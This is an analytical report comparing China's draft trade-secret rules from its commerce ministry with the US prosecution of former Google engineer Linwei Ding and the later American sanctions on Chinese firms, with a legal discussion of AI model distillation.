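A company could apply to MOFCOM to have the measures lifted after it had corrected its conduct, stopped the infringement, removed the danger and compensated for the losses. This would be difficult for a company that denies taking anything, because it would have to pay compensation for an infringement it says never happened. MOFCOM could also review the measures on its own initiative. While the measures were in force, a Chinese company that needed to deal with the targeted company could ask for an exemption.

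### The Google engineer

The United States has used both prosecution and sanctions in the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages contained know-how for building the machines that train models, rather than a model itself. They described Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

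While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In November 2023 Ding presented the company in Beijing at an event held by the investment firm MiraclePlus, according to The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026). Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's Google badge while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was in the office. In December 2023 Ding downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

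On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria had already ruled that the foreign government didn't need to have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. It didn't need to have received the secrets either, PYMNTS reports.

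On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage because the evidence of his intentions dated from after he had finished uploading the files. Ding completed the uploads in spring 2023, then praised China's AI policies to investors and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai late that year. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

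The theft convictions stood. Prosecutors asked for 70 months in prison and the defence for three months of home confinement, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervision. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months too low for such a "systematic and brazen" theft. He also ordered Ding to pay restitution of almost $190,000 and a fine. NDTV Profit gives the fine as $25,000, but Soha and Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* give it as $2,500.

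The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). If it wins, the appeal court can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls the standard for such an appeal demanding. But the court must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution, so the department still has a real chance.

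### Sanctions on the start-up and its backer

On 19 October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related firms. Two are funds that MiraclePlus manages, and one of those funds owns the third, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023. The Act requires sanctions on foreign people and companies that knowingly take part in, benefit from or significantly support a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to US security, foreign policy or the economy. The government first used it in February 2026, against a Russian, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering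 Trade Secrets* (2026).

The Act covers only thefts committed since it became law. Ding did much of his uploading in 2022, but he continued into the spring of 2023 and downloaded the files that December. He is not on the list himself, probably because he was a lawful permanent US resident and the Act applies only to foreign persons.

OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, lists five restrictions on the MiraclePlus funds in its notice *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). The most important one freezes their property under American jurisdiction and bans almost all transactions with them, except imports of goods. The other four limit loans, foreign exchange, bank transfers and investment. The Act requires at least five measures from a list of 12 against a company, so the government chose the minimum.

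Companies have until 19 January 2027 to end their dealings with MiraclePlus and the three related firms, but there is no such period for dealings with Zhisuan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

MiraclePlus denies the State Department's main claim against it, which is that the firm gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a share of the company. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus said it had never invested in Zhisuan and that nobody had contacted it before the sanctions. The firm said it was in talks to have them lifted. Investment records should show whether it invested, but the government didn't have to prove its claim in court before freezing the firm's assets. EconoTimes notes that the government's finding doesn't mean MiraclePlus itself took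 anything from Google.

MiraclePlus matters to Chinese AI because it backs many young companies. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, founded it as the successor to the Chinese branch of Y Combinator, the American start-up programme. It has invested in SiliconFlow, which runs AI models for customers, and in AgiBot, which makes robots. Neither company is on the list, but American investors may now be warier of any start-up that has MiraclePlus as a shareholder.

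China's commerce ministry opposed the sanctions the next day. A spokesperson said the progress of Chinese AI companies came from long-term research and investment, not theft, according to Global Times. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if the United States didn't change course.

Sanctions let the American government act where a prosecution might fail. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026) notes that lawsuits and criminal cases often fall short when the people who benefit are overseas. Cases can also fail after years of work. Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* reports that in 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against a group of Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial. The department had accused them of stealing a method for making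 titanium dioxide from the chemical company DuPont.

### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The White House had already made a similar accusation against China and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web. China's commerce ministry and Moonshot have denied such accusations. Anthropic made more detailed accusations of its own on 10 September.

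Trade secret law is hard to apply to distillation because the distiller receives only the model's answers, which aren't secret because the American company sells them to its customers. The weights and training methods are secret, but the distiller never sees them. American law also allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works.

An American company would have two better arguments. The first is that using false accounts is misrepresentation, which American law treats as an improper way to obtain a secret. The second draws on *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that copying a huge number of insurance quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A lab could argue that its model is like that database. The comparison is imperfect, because the quotes came directly from the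 database, whereas a distiller trains new weights to imitate the original model's behaviour.

The second argument applies if the distiller tricked a model into revealing reasoning that the company normally hides from customers. That reasoning is much closer to a trade secret than an ordinary answer is, because the company has tried to keep it confidential.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act uses the same definition of a trade secret as American criminal law, so the government would need to show that a distiller had taken one before imposing sanctions under the Act. It could use other powers, such as export controls, without showing this. Ding's case was much simpler because he had copied confidential documents.

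### The two systems compared

The table compares MOFCOM's draft with the two American methods used in Ding's case.

| | China: draft Special Provisions | United States: prosecution | United States: sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the secret | "Chinese trade secret" undefined; the usual test is in China IP Law Update's translation of the Trade Secret Provisions | Valuable information that isn't generally known and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect | Same as for prosecution, but the secret must belong to an American person or company |
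| Link to national interest | Danger or actual threat to sovereignty, security or development interests | None for theft; intended or known benefit to a foreign government or its agent for espionage | Significant threat to security, foreign policy or the economy |
| Who decides | MOFCOM | Jury and judge | The executive branch |
| Standard of proof | None given | Beyond reasonable doubt | No criminal standard; officials need a reasonable basis in their records |
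| Penalty | Bans on trade, investment and entry; a fine of unstated size | For an individual, up to 10 years and $250,000 per theft count, or 15 years and $5 million per espionage count | At least five measures for a company, such as frozen assets |
| Appeal | Application to MOFCOM; access to the courts unclear | Appeal to a higher court | Request for removal, or a lawsuit in a federal court |

MOFCOM's draft is much closer to the American sanctions than to the prosecution. Under both the draft and the sanctions, officials can punish a foreign company without a trial, and the company may not learn of the case until it is penalized. MiraclePlus has a clear right to sue in an American court, although judges usually defer to the government on national security, while a company under MOFCOM's measures could not count on a hearing.

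Article 219-1 of China's Criminal Law resembles the American offence of economic espionage, but Chinese prosecutors don't need to prove a link to a foreign government. The gap in the evidence about Ding's intentions might not have mattered under a rule like that.

### Is the draft a response to the sanctions?

MOFCOM published the draft seven days after the American sanctions and six days after threatening countermeasures. The draft's title, Protecting China's Trade Secrets, resembles that of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, and both cover thefts that threaten the nation and list penalties to choose from. But MOFCOM has not linked the draft to the American measures. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, said there was no official indication that the draft was a response, and described it as part of a longer effort to strengthen China's laws on foreign trade (Yin, 2026,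 *China seeks input on new rules to protect trade secrets*).

The dates partly support him. SAMR's 2020 draft of the Trade Secret Provisions would have covered anyone, from any country, who infringed the secrets of a "Chinese" rights holder. A 2024 draft revision of the Foreign Trade Law, one of the two laws the Special Provisions are based on, included protection for intellectual property connected with foreign trade. In mid-2026 MOFCOM talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about punishing theft. On 22 June the ministry issued measures that let it investigate and act against foreigners who threaten China's supply chains, according to National Law Review.

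MOFCOM was also carrying out a much larger programme at the time. Akin dates its new export controls to 13–19 October, so most of them came before the sanctions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) interprets the October rules as an attempt to gain new leverage over other countries. If so, MOFCOM would have had a reason to want the Special Provisions even without Ding's case. Since 1 December, separate investment rules have allowed the authorities to restrict foreign companies that harm Chinese investors, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

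Most likely, MOFCOM already wanted a power of this kind, and the sanctions affected when it published the draft. It had known since February that the United States was willing to use its Act, so it had eight months to prepare an equivalent. The draft has only ten articles and omits basic procedures, which might mean that MOFCOM finished it in a hurry or, equally, that it wanted to keep its options open.
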